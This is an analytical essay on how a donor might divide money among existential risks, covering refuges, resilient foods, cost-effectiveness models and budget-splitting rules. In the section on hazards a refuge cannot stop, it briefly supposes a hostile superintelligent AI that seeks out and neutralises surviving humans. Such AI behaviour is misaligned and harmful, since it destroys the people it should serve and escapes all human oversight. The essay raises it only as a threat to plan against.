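The drawbacks depend on how much people slow down. A general slowdown would delay vaccines, clean energy, asteroid detection and safety research. Extra time makes a dangerous technology safer only if people use the time to learn how to control it. Enforcing the slowdown might be dangerous too. Bostrom has argued that a world in which small groups could cause enormous destruction might need extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing. Cremer and Kemp point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

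Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and fairly for another billion years. By that definition, permanently stopping technological development to prevent an existential catastrophe would cause one. A donor who wants to prevent extinction and collapse wouldn't object to a permanent stop on these grounds, and neither view rules out a delay.

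Delaying advanced AI can be well worthwhile even if other risks continue in the meantime. If the transition to advanced AI carries a 15% risk, everything else carries a 5% risk per century, and a successful transition would remove those other risks, then a century's delay would improve the odds of survival only if it brought the transition risk below about 10.5%, because humanity would face the 5% risk while it waited. A ten-year delay would have to lower the transition risk by only about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would do nothing about the other risks, humanity would face them whether it waited or not, so any reduction in the transition risk would make it safer. People would still go without the medicines and wealth that the technology might have brought them in those years.

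These figures support a short delay to a particular technology over an attempt to hold back knowledge in general, provided enough countries would take part. But a moratorium on one dangerous line of research is targeted work, because it aims to lower one named risk.

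## General resilience and threats nobody has foreseen

Vaccines, arms treaties and moratoriums work only against dangers that somebody has already identified. They do nothing about the 1 in 30 risk that Ord assigns to unforeseen man-made threats. The donor cannot aim a project at such threats, but she could still pay for protection that works whatever the cause.

Ord supports his estimate by arguing that the leading scientists of 1930, if asked to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, would have missed most of the ones in his book. He sees no sign that people have since become slower at creating or discovering new risks. This is a good reason to think that today's lists are incomplete too, but it doesn't show that the missing risks add up to 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300. Ord says that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for unforeseen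 threats means a range of about 1% to 10%.

*Focus on Civilizational Resilience over Cause Areas*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from such threats to a large shift in spending. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Some unknown threats are as serious as the known ones.
2. People will discover some of these in time to prevent them, as arguably happened with AI.
3. They will discover others too late.
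4. Only general resilience can prevent or soften the threats that people discover too late.
5. So people who want to reduce catastrophic risk should put far more effort into general resilience.

The fourth step is true only if "resilience" is defined broadly. The post counts better decision-making in institutions as resilience, although that would mostly help prevent disasters. It helps to separate the stages at which general protection could work.

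### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a threat must get through to cause extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from reaching a global scale. If both fail, only resilience remains. The chance of extinction from any one threat is then a product:

extinction risk = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails

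Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone releases an engineered virus, a 20% chance that health services then fail to contain it, and a 5% chance that the resulting worldwide pandemic leads to extinction. The risk of extinction is 10% × 20% × 5%, or 0.1%. Halving any of these probabilities halves the total risk. But cutting the 10% by one percentage point lowers the total by a tenth, while cutting the 5% by one point lowers it by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities people could halve the most times.

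This favours neglected layers. Suppose that doubling the money spent on a layer halves its chance of failing, and that prevention already gets $1 billion while resilience gets $10 million. The donor's $10 million would lower the risk of extinction by about 1% if she spent it on prevention and by 50% if she spent it on resilience.

But people may neglect a layer because work on it would do little good. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, the damage would be global almost at once, so spending on response would achieve very little. It makes more sense to look for asteroids, deflect them and prepare to feed people after an impact.

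With a large budget, it is usually best to fund all three layers, because the best projects in each one run out. The best split depends on how quickly each layer's chance of failure falls as spending rises. If those chances fall in proportion to spending raised to the powers −a, −b and −c, the best shares are in the ratio a : b : c, whatever the starting probabilities, so equal shares are best only if the three powers are equal. This argument applies more to the world's budget than to the donor's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a small budget may run out before the best layer stops being the best, so the donor could reasonably put everything into one layer.

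If the donor wants to save lives as well as prevent extinction, she has more reason to fund prevention and response. In the virus example, a measure that only helps the last survivors leaves the 2% chance of a worldwide pandemic unchanged. Food stores are an exception among resilience measures, since they could keep billions of people alive.

All three layers offer some protection against unforeseen threats. Broad prevention can sometimes stop a threat nobody has identified, which targeted work cannot do. For example, laboratories can adopt general safety rules, and researchers can scan regularly for new dangers. Governments can also keep emergency teams ready and store their plans for a power cut on paper.

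### Refuges as safety barriers

Engineers often have to protect systems against failures they have not imagined. In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) proposes borrowing two of their methods. One is the safety factor, a margin between what a system can bear and what its operators allow. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tons, the authorities might limit traffic to 50 or even 10, in case the calculations are wrong. Humanity's large population, spread over most of the planet's land, already provides a similar margin.

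Safety barriers are a series of obstacles, each of which should be able to stop a failure on its own. A medieval fortress had a moat, then high walls, then soldiers with boiling oil, and sometimes a secret way out. The barriers should be as different from one another as possible, and independent, so that losing one does not mean losing the next. If they all depend on the same electricity grid, a single power cut could disable them all.

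Jebari's main example is a permanently occupied underground refuge. Cold War shelters were empty until an emergency, so someone carrying a slow-acting engineered germ could have brought it inside before anyone knew there was an epidemic. Each refuge would house about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, who would serve for a year or so before others replaced them. The government would choose residents at random, as American courts choose jurors, and quarantine them for a few weeks before they entered. The refuge would have a small nuclear reactor to power indoor farms and fish tanks, enough supplies for decades, and doors that residents could seal from inside. They would also have tools, solar panels and manuals for rebuilding industry, because earlier generations have used up most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach.

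He bases his cost estimate on an Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would be far cheaper than a colony of 80 people on the Moon, which he estimates would cost about $700 billion plus $150 billion a year.

A Moon colony is easy to improve on, however, so a better test is whether a refuge adds much to the protection people already have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention Beckstead's argument that it would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and the users of existing shelters might survive anyway. Another problem is that Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, which conflicts with the plan to take in 150 new residents a year, since some 1,500 people would know the location after a decade.

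The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* describes the ideal refuge as completely independent of the Earth's surface. A refuge could achieve this underground, under water or in space. Few existing shelters come close, so a new refuge would add the most by providing this independence. The donor's $10 million would not be enough to build one, but it could pay for a design study and a trial of how well people live together in confinement.

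### Can resilience do without probabilities?

The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" for a rare, high-impact event that lies outside normal expectations. Jebari applies the term to extinction threats that nobody has foreseen. The four critics of *The Precipice* treat every existential risk as a black swan, including those on Ord's list. They argue that standard statistics cannot predict events without precedent and that experts do little better. They point to the banks that trusted their calculations before the 2008 crash. They say humanity should strengthen the systems it needs to survive and rebuild, rather than estimate each risk.

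Humanity has no single reserve that it can use against every catastrophe. A bank can prepare for unknown losses because all its losses are in money, so the same capital covers a bad mortgage, a fraud or a currency crash. A sealed bunker keeps out a virus but cannot feed a continent after a volcanic eruption. Stored grain would help with that, but it does nothing to stop a virus.

*No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world would best withstand nuclear war, asteroids, large eruptions, cyberattacks, solar storms and pandemics, found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of disasters, but even it would depend on continued international trade. The features that help can also conflict. Isolation, for instance, protects an island from infection but makes it harder to import medicines and spare parts.

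Anyone who builds general protection therefore has to judge, at least implicitly, which kinds of disaster are likely. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen threats at 1 in 30, or about 3.3 percentage points. Suppose refuges halve the risk from some of these threats and do nothing about the rest. They would reduce the total risk by about 0.17 points if they work against a tenth of it, and by 0.83 points if they work against half. Allowing for Ord's factor of three in either direction widens the range to between 0.06 and 2.5 points.

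The Forum post suggests giving general resilience between 5% and 50% of all effort, by scaling up current work between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold. Its author admits that these figures assume some prior probability of unknown disasters and, in a reply to a comment, that the multiple is not based on a survey of present spending. The critics of *The Precipice* would build resilience up to an "acceptable level" and then turn to specific risks, but they do not say what level is acceptable, and no one could without some idea of how likely the disasters are. They also concede that their approach counts part of the population as an acceptable loss.

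Still, the black swan argument is partly right. A protective measure, especially a cheap one, may be worth buying under almost any plausible set of probabilities, and then the donor need not settle on one set. That is a reason to prefer robust measures, which a later section discusses, but each measure has to be shown to be robust, and calling it "resilience" is not enough.

### Hazards that a refuge cannot stop

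Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify threats by how they might reach the last survivors. A pandemic spreads through people, so it may miss a sealed community. An asteroid strike or a nuclear war could leave survivors in a habitat that no longer produces food, but those with supplies can wait for it to recover. A deadly burst of radiation from space could strike everywhere at once. An intelligent enemy could search for survivors, anticipate their plans and attack their shelters.

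Hostile AI would belong to this last group. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the difference. Muehlhauser expected enough people to survive nuclear wars, engineered viruses and many asteroid impacts in stocked bunkers, but thought a superintelligent machine could find and neutralise anyone it recognised as a threat to its goals.

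Suppose, for example, that a nuclear winter, a pandemic or hostile AI might get past both prevention and response, and that a refuge would halve the chance of extinction after either of the first two but make no difference against hostile AI.

| Hazard | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance that extinction follows | Extinction risk now | With the refuge | With half as many AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
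| Nuclear winter | 2% | 10% | 0.20 points | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pandemic | 1% | 10% | 0.10 points | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hostile AI | 1% | 90% | 0.90 points | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | 1.20 points | 1.05 | 0.75 |

The refuge helps against two of the three hazards and covers three-quarters of the likely catastrophes, but it reduces risk by only 0.15 points. Halving the chance of an AI catastrophe reduces it by 0.45. If a refuge costs $20 billion, which is Jebari's higher figure, prevention reduces risk more per dollar as long as it costs less than $60 billion.

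The conclusion depends on the 1% figure for hostile AI. If it were below a third of 1%, the refuge would save more. Someone who thinks AI is the largest threat should therefore expect less from refuges than someone who worries mainly about war and disease. A refuge will also protect against few unforeseen threats if most of them turn out to be new technologies that can act on their own or that hostile people can aim.

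### Would civilisation recover?

Food stores and refuges prevent an existential catastrophe only if the survivors eventually rebuild. Some people think this is nearly certain, so that only extinction matters for the distant future. Beckstead, writing for a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, thought recovery was much more likely than not, but that the remaining doubt was important. Disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people are far more likely than extinction. If they are 20 times as likely, for example, a 5% chance of failing to recover makes them as dangerous in the long run.

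History provides little evidence about how civilisation would fare after a large nuclear war or engineered pandemic. The Black Death killed perhaps 30–60% of Europe's population and civilisation carried on, but that was centuries before modern science and industry. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 3–5% of the world's people, and the Second World War killed 2–4%. Neither ended scientific progress, but such a war or pandemic could kill many times more people.

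Whether survivors would industrialise again also depends on why industrial civilisation first arose, and historians disagree about that. David Christian told Beckstead that some form of industrialisation was practically inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. He pointed out that societies in Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific developed along similar lines with little contact. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued instead that it took an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody would have invented antibiotics or computers. Survivors would very probably industrialise again if Christian is right, but might not if Mokyr is. Even then, they would have an advantage over the first inventors, since they would know from old books and machines that it could be done.

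A slow recovery would be dangerous mainly because of the weapons people already know how to make. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, rates extinction from natural causes as extremely unlikely. On Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, a delay of a thousand years would add only about a 0.1% chance of it. But survivors might still have nuclear or biological weapons, and Beckstead worried that they would use them in a poorer and more violent world. He also feared that an authoritarian state could take over and make its power permanent.

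A disaster might also frighten people into preparing for the next one. Beckstead doubted that this would make up for the damage, because people learn lessons that are too specific. Campaigners often cite the 1918 pandemic when arguing for better defences against disease, but it did not make anyone more careful with nuclear weapons.

### Resilient foods and AI safety

The most detailed attempt to compare general protection with targeted work concerns food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that the world stores about half a year's supply of food. By one estimate, if smoke from cities burning in a war blocked the sun for five years, about 90% of the war's survivors would starve. Storing enough for everyone would be very expensive. Resilient foods are those people could produce with little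 sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Governments would need research and plans in advance to expand production quickly.

The comparison uses a Monte Carlo model. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times to see how often each answer comes up. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one version, partly from a survey of researchers, and Sandberg chose them for the other. These are the main average values for food:

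| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that research and planning would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the work stays useful | 20 | about 75 |

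For AI, both versions assume that about 500 safety researchers will be at work by the time dangerous systems arrive, that each costs $6 million over a career, and that doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes.

Resilient foods beat AI safety in both versions. In the survey version, the next dollar for resilient foods was on average 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety, with a 98% probability that food was better. In Sandberg's version, it was 100 times as cost-effective, with a 99% probability. The hundred-millionth dollar was still 6 times as cost-effective in the survey version and 4 times in Sandberg's, with probabilities of 84% and 93% that food was better. The result reversed only when Denkenberger and colleagues moved three to five of the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once. They add that these probabilities cover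 only the uncertainty inside the model, and that doubts about the model itself lower their confidence considerably.

They also had an interest in the outcome. All four were associated with research on resilient foods, though two had also published on AI safety. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops such foods, sent the survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of those were affiliated with the Alliance, and two had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the answers in favour of food.

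The inputs for nuclear war also look high next to Ord's. A 0.6% yearly chance of war and a 42% loss give an expected loss of about 0.25 percentage points a year, or 25 points over a century. Sandberg's figures give 3.5 points, and Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 0.1. The figures are not quite comparable, since the model also counts partial losses of potential, but the gap is very wide.

Putting Ord's figure into Sandberg's version would divide the advantage of food by about 35. Ord also gives AI a 10% risk, about twice the model's average, which halves the remaining advantage. The next dollar for food would then be about 1.5 times as good as one for AI safety, and the hundred-millionth dollar would be about one-seventeenth as good. So on Ord's numbers, the first and cheapest steps, such as making sure governments know these foods exist, are still worth funding, but the full programme does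 much less good than AI safety work.

Sandberg's assumption that the work stays useful for about 75 years may also be too generous. Denkenberger and colleagues note that advanced AI would cut the benefit short, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If it arrived in 15 years, research on food would be useful for only a fifth as long.

A donor who distrusts these long-term figures can look at the lives that food research might save in this generation. Denkenberger's group estimated in an earlier study that preparing for disasters that cut the world's harvest by about a tenth would cost between $0.20 and $400 per life saved. If that is roughly right, it compares well with bed nets, and the comparison requires no view about whether civilisation would recover or how dangerous AI is.

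### Protection and the motive to prevent

Leaders who know that most people would survive a nuclear war might try less hard to avoid one. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver with good insurance takes more risks.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the size of this moral hazard using evidence from the 1980s, when scientists warned that the smoke from a nuclear war could cause worldwide famine. Mikhail Gorbachev later gave these warnings as one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. The expected death toll rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, while arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. Since the warheads removed were the least destructive, the potential damage fell by perhaps 10%. Dividing 10% by a rise of roughly 1,000%, they concluded that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of resilient foods by about 1%. The two versions of their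 model use averages of 4% and 0.4% for this reduction.

This is probably too low. If a tenfold rise in expected deaths reduced a war's damage by 10%, then a food plan that cut expected deaths to a tenth might reverse that reduction and make a war about 11% more damaging. Suppose the plan prevents 30% of the long-term loss from a war of a given size. With the larger war, the loss would be 70% × 1.11, or about 78% of the loss from the original war without the plan. The plan would then prevent 22% of the loss instead of 30%, so moral hazard would cancel about a quarter of its benefit.

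Even so, most of the benefit remains. The food plan would have to make nuclear war 43% more likely or more damaging to cancel its benefit, and a refuge that halved the chance of a catastrophe causing extinction would have to double the chance of the catastrophe. Nothing in the Cold War record suggests an effect that large, though one episode is weak evidence, and Gorbachev had other reasons to disarm, including a failing economy.

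Preparing for asteroids and volcanoes creates no moral hazard, because they do not respond to incentives. Moral hazard also depends on who gets the protection. The worst case is a shelter reserved for the officials who decide whether to go to war, and many governments built shelters of this kind during the Cold War. Jebari's lottery would give a president no better chance of a place than anyone else.

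## Rules for dividing a budget among several risks

AI safety, pathogen screening and resilient foods may all deserve some money, so the donor still has to decide how to divide her $10 million. A government or a large foundation faces the same question with far more money. The usual rules start from what an extra dollar would achieve against each risk. That depends on how large the risk is, how hard it is to reduce, and how much others already spend on it.

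### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known rule multiplies these three things together. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and 80,000 Hours have both used an informal version to choose causes. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the EA Forum, defines the three parts as ratios:

importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

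neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the ratios cancels out the share solved and the percentage increase, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal return.

Suppose that engineered pandemics account for 3 percentage points of existential risk, that the world spends $500 million a year on preventing the worst ones, and that each 1% increase in spending would remove 0.05% of the pandemic risk. The donor's $10 million is a 2% increase, so it would remove about 0.1% of that risk, or 0.003 percentage points.

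The formula is true by definition, whatever the relation between spending and results. For the same reason, as the post points out, the formula alone is not evidence about the prospects for future work, so someone still has to estimate the 0.05%.

The four critics of *The Precipice* complain that Ord explains this formula but hardly tries to estimate tractability, which can change the ranking of risks. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk and engineered pandemics a 3% risk, and both receive the same amount of money. On importance alone, AI ranks first by more than three to one. But if doubling the budget for each would remove 2% of the AI risk and 10% of the pandemic risk, the extra money would reduce AI risk by 0.2 percentage points and pandemic risk by 0.3. The critics think such a gap in tractability is plausible because biologists understand pandemics fairly well and most of the remaining work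 is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen.

There is a reason to think that such gaps are usually modest. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived the three-part formula from a model of a problem that might be easy or extremely hard. If people have spent z on the problem so far and a solution would be worth B, an extra dollar is worth

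k × B ÷ z

Here B is the importance, 1/z is the neglectedness and k is the tractability. He assumes that the cost of a solution is equally likely to fall within any doubling of spending, up to some limit y. This gives

k = p ÷ ln(y/z)

where p is the chance that spending y would be enough and ln is the natural logarithm. If there is an even chance that 100 times the spending so far would solve the problem, k is about 0.11. If an even chance requires 10,000 times the spending so far, k is about 0.054. The second problem looks a hundred times harder but is only half as tractable, because it too might turn out to be easy.

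Cotton-Barratt therefore expects that in most cases this part of tractability will change the answer by no more than a factor of ten. He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and for those certain to be hard, like sending people to other stars.

By Ord's estimates, AI is 100,000 times as large a risk as asteroids, so accounting for tractability is unlikely to reverse their ranking. But AI is only three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics, and an ordinary difference in tractability could easily reverse that ranking. The critics are therefore right about AI and pandemics, the comparison that matters most to a donor.

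Neglectedness is also more complicated than it looks. Cotton-Barratt's model was designed for discoveries that people will make sooner or later, where extra money brings the benefit forward. His nuclear fusion example assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. On these assumptions, each extra dollar is worth about $22.

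A donor judging how neglected an existential risk is should count all the money people will have spent on it before the catastrophe, because a solution has to arrive by then. Suppose AI safety has received $500 million so far but will have received $5 billion by the time dangerous systems arrive. A $10 million donation equals 2% of the current total but only 0.2% of the final one. AI safety would then be only a tenth as neglected as current spending suggests, unless early money achieves more than late money.

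### Spending in proportion to risk

Ord's Principle of Proportionality is a rule for dividing a budget without estimates of tractability. If risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. By his estimates of the risks, AI should then receive a hundred times as much as nuclear war.

Ord credits the idea to Cotton-Barratt. When the critics looked for its source, they found an article that stated it only as a conjecture. Their description fits Cotton-Barratt's companion to the piece on unknown difficulty. In the companion, he considers a field with many problems, where people know how much each solution would be worth but not how hard any of the problems is. He conjectures that they should work on all the problems at once, with resources proportional to the benefits, but he sees no easy way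 to analyse this case and offers no proof.

The rule is easy to prove if one assumes a particular relation between money and results. Suppose that spending x on a risk of size p reduces it by

p × k × log(x)

with the same k for every risk. Each doubling of the money then removes the same fraction of the risk, and an extra dollar reduces it in proportion to p/x. If p/x is higher for one risk than for another, moving a dollar to the first reduces the total. No such move can help once p/x is equal everywhere, so the best x is proportional to p. For risks of 10%, 3% and 1%, the shares are about 71%, 21% and 7%.

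If the tractabilities differ, the best shares are proportional to p × k instead. In the example where doubling the money removed 2% of the AI risk and 10% of the pandemic risk, pandemics should receive 60% of the combined budget, even though the AI risk is more than three times as large.

In a note, Ord gives a reason to expect that larger risks are easier to reduce by a given number of percentage points. He suggests that changing the odds of an event by a given factor takes about the same effort whatever the event. Halving the odds of a 10% risk lowers it to about 5.3%, and halving the odds of a 1% risk lowers it to about 0.5%. Both risks fall by nearly half, which is roughly what an equal k implies. This is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the risks, but we know more than that about pandemics and AI.

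### Why returns might be logarithmic

The logarithm matters as much as the equal k. Cotton-Barratt argues for it by imagining a field whose problems vary widely in difficulty, with roughly as many costing between $1 million and $10 million to solve as between $10 million and $100 million. If people solve the easiest problems first, and hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, each tenfold increase in spending solves about the same number of problems and does about the same amount of good.

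He also tried a case where people don't know which problems are easy and work on all the unsolved ones equally. He gave the field 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. In his spreadsheet, an extra dollar achieved about a quarter as much after 1,000 units of spending as after 200, which is close to the fifth expected under logarithmic returns. The fit was worse when few problems remained, but it was close again with 200 problems spread over a wider range.

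Drug development provides some evidence that research has logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed about the same while spending grew exponentially. If spending doubles at regular intervals and results arrive at a steady rate, each doubling produces the same number of results. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported a similar pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that drug approvals may have stayed flat for other reasons.

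The formula cannot hold at every level of spending. If each doubling removed 5% of the original risk, twenty doublings would eliminate it. The formula also implies that the first cent spent on a problem is infinitely valuable. It describes the middle of a field's development, but research on several existential risks may still be near the beginning.

### Other return curves

Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors increased with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with something closer to its square root in new ones. Counting first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress, but the difference between these two relations has a large effect on how the budget is divided.

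With square-root returns, four times as much money does twice as much good. An extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to p/√x, and the best shares are proportional to p², so the 10% risk should get a hundred times as much as the 1% risk. Returns might also diminish faster than logarithmically. If each doubling of spending halves the remaining risk, the best shares are proportional to √p.

| How results depend on spending | Share for the 10% risk | Share for the 3% risk | Share for the 1% risk |
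|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling halves the remaining risk | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Logarithmic | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| Square root | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Every dollar achieves as much as the first | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing the wrong one of these splits wastes less money than the large differences between them suggest. If returns follow a square root and the world uses the logarithmic split, the result is the same as if it had wasted 7% of its money and divided the rest correctly. The opposite mistake is equivalent to wasting about 17%. Giving each risk a third regardless of its size is worse under both curves, equivalent to wasting 29% if returns are logarithmic and 41% if they follow a square root. The proportional split is therefore a reasonable compromise for a large funder unsure which of these two curves is right.

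A proportional split can fail badly if results arrive all at once. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from a model in which spending achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the whole problem is solved. Suppose the budget is 100 units and each of the three risks costs 80 units to solve. The proportional split of 71, 21 and 7 would solve none of them, while spending 80 on the largest would remove all 10 percentage points of that risk.

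Some real projects achieve nothing unless they are fully funded. NASA's asteroid telescope, for example, will cost about $1.2 billion and couldn't find any asteroids if it were only half built. A donor with $10 million should therefore find out whether anyone will pay for the rest of a project. If it needs $50 million, her gift may decide whether it happens when others have promised $42 million, but may achieve nothing when nobody else has promised anything.

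A threshold is not always a reason to concentrate spending, because people often don't know where it is. Suppose solving a problem will cost somewhere between $10 million and $10 billion, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the true cost. Raising spending from $10 million to $20 million has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. Once spending has reached $1 billion without success, another $10 million has only about a 0.4% chance of crossing it. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of spending, even though the problem is all or nothing. So the case for spreading money over several risks is strongest when people know least about how hard the risks are to solve.

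### One donor and the whole world

The proportional split applies to the world's spending as a whole. Ord advises individuals to help move that spending towards the ideal, which usually means giving everything to one risk.

Suppose the world currently spends 20 units on the 10% risk, 70 on the 3% risk and 10 on the 1% risk, where a unit is $10 million. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, these are the values of the next unit:

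| Risk | Current spending | Best split of the same total | Value of the next unit (p/x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 71 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 70 | 21 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 0.1 |

The donor's one unit does five times as much good on the 10% risk as on the next best choice. If she instead copied the ideal 71/21/7 split, she would achieve about a quarter less. She would have to give 80 units, or $800 million, before the 1% risk became equally attractive. She should give nothing to the 3% risk until she has given nearly $2.3 billion, because others already spend so much on it.

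An investor diversifies because losing all her money would hurt much more than losing part of it. This reason doesn't apply to a donor who is trying to make the total risk as low as possible, so she can concentrate her budget on one risk without being reckless. If her project fails, she has lost a chance to reduce the risk, but she hasn't made humanity any less safe.

Her first choice doesn't depend much on the returns curve. With square-root returns, the next unit is still worth about six times as much on the 10% risk as on either of the others. But the 3% risk now ranks slightly ahead of the 1% risk, reversing their earlier order. She can be fairly confident about where the money is most needed, but she would need to know more about returns to rank all three.

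Concentration also reduces the research a donor must do. If it costs $500,000 to learn enough about a field to choose good projects, a donor with $10 million who funds three fields spends $1.5 million on research before making any grants. For a foundation with $1 billion, the same research would take only 0.15% of the budget.

The same calculation applies to choosing a career, adjusted for what a person is good at. In the example, an hour of average work on the 10% risk is worth almost twelve times as much as an hour on the 3% risk. A virologist should therefore stay with pandemics if she would be more than twelve times as productive there as in AI safety. Someone choosing a first degree is unlikely to have so large an advantage in one field, but someone who has spent twenty years in a laboratory and cannot program could easily have one.

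Once a field has only a few places left to fill, people should also consider what others could do instead. Suppose Anna would contribute 10 units of work to AI safety or 8 to pandemics, while Ben would contribute 9 to AI safety or 3 to pandemics, and each field needs one of them. They contribute 13 units in total if Anna takes the AI job because she is better at it, but 17 if she takes the pandemic job and Ben takes the AI job.

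### When other donors reason the same way

The advice to give everything to one risk assumes that the donor's gift is small compared with what others spend. It could go wrong if many donors followed it at once. Suppose 100 donors with $10 million each look at the same figures and all choose the 10% risk. After 80 gifts, giving to the 1% risk would do just as much good, so some of the last 20 donors should have chosen it.

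In this case, the donors lose less than 0.1% of what they could have achieved together. A thousand such donors would achieve about 7% less than with the best division. The harm from following the crowd is small as long as returns diminish gradually, but it is much larger if everyone chooses the same organisation. For example, if an institute can use only $30 million and ten donors each give it $10 million, $70 million goes unused.

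Donors can avoid this by giving in turn and announcing their gifts, so that later donors can see the new totals. If they can't communicate, each could work out how a single fund with all their money would divide it, then divide their own gift in the same proportions. With 100 donors, each would give 98% to the 10% risk and 2% to the 1% risk. Nobody needs to know what the others have given, provided they all reason the same way. A donor who is wrong about this and is really giving alone loses very little by following the rule.

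Large funders may also react to her gift. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they don't, but he thinks the gift could either increase or reduce their funding. A successful early project might attract other money to the field. Established funders might later decide that the field has enough and move elsewhere.

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a pandemic project and a foundation responds by cutting its own pandemic spending by the same amount. Her gift then pays, in effect, for whatever the foundation supports instead. If that is 80% as good as her chosen project, her gift achieves 80% of what she expected. If it has little value, her gift achieves almost nothing, however large and neglected the pandemic risk seemed. It is often worth asking the foundation what it would do.

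### When averting a catastrophe is expensive

Everything so far assumes that spending on one risk doesn't change how much people would benefit from averting another. This is a good approximation when spending $10 million, but may not be for a programme that takes several per cent of a country's income or prevents its economy from collapsing.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that applying a standard cost-benefit test to each catastrophe separately can lead society to avert too many of them, or the wrong ones. The test compares the cost of averting a catastrophe with the most that people would be willing to pay to avert it.

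In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless someone averts them. Each halves consumption (everything people use and enjoy) at that date. Averting either costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the future date. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so losses hurt more as people get poorer. Falling from 1 to a half reduces welfare by 1, and falling from a half to a quarter reduces it by 2.

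| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would be willing to give up 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe alone. Since the cost is only 35%, both projects pass the test. Yet averting exactly one is best, though averting both is still better than doing nothing.

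This is because the 40% applies if the other catastrophe is going to happen. That catastrophe would leave people poor, so a second halving would be terrible. Once the other catastrophe is averted, people will be richer and can bear a halving more easily. They would then give up only a third of what they have left to avert the second one, which is less than averting it would cost.

The first project's benefit makes the second project less worthwhile. Martin and Pindyck stress that each sacrifice makes the next more painful, but this does not explain the result. The first sacrifice reduces consumption by 35% whether or not people go on to avert the second catastrophe, so it does not affect that choice.

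### Benefits add, costs multiply

In their full model, several kinds of catastrophe strike at random and can happen repeatedly. Each one permanently reduces consumption by some fraction. Averting a kind of catastrophe requires a permanent tax on consumption. Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to avert it, and τ the share it actually costs. If losses hurt as much as in the simple example, the benefit and cost in terms of welfare are

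B = 1/(1 − w) − 1

K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score:

score = (1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

Martin and Pindyck write that "benefits add, costs multiply", meaning that as the list of projects grows, the total cost in welfare grows faster than the total benefit.

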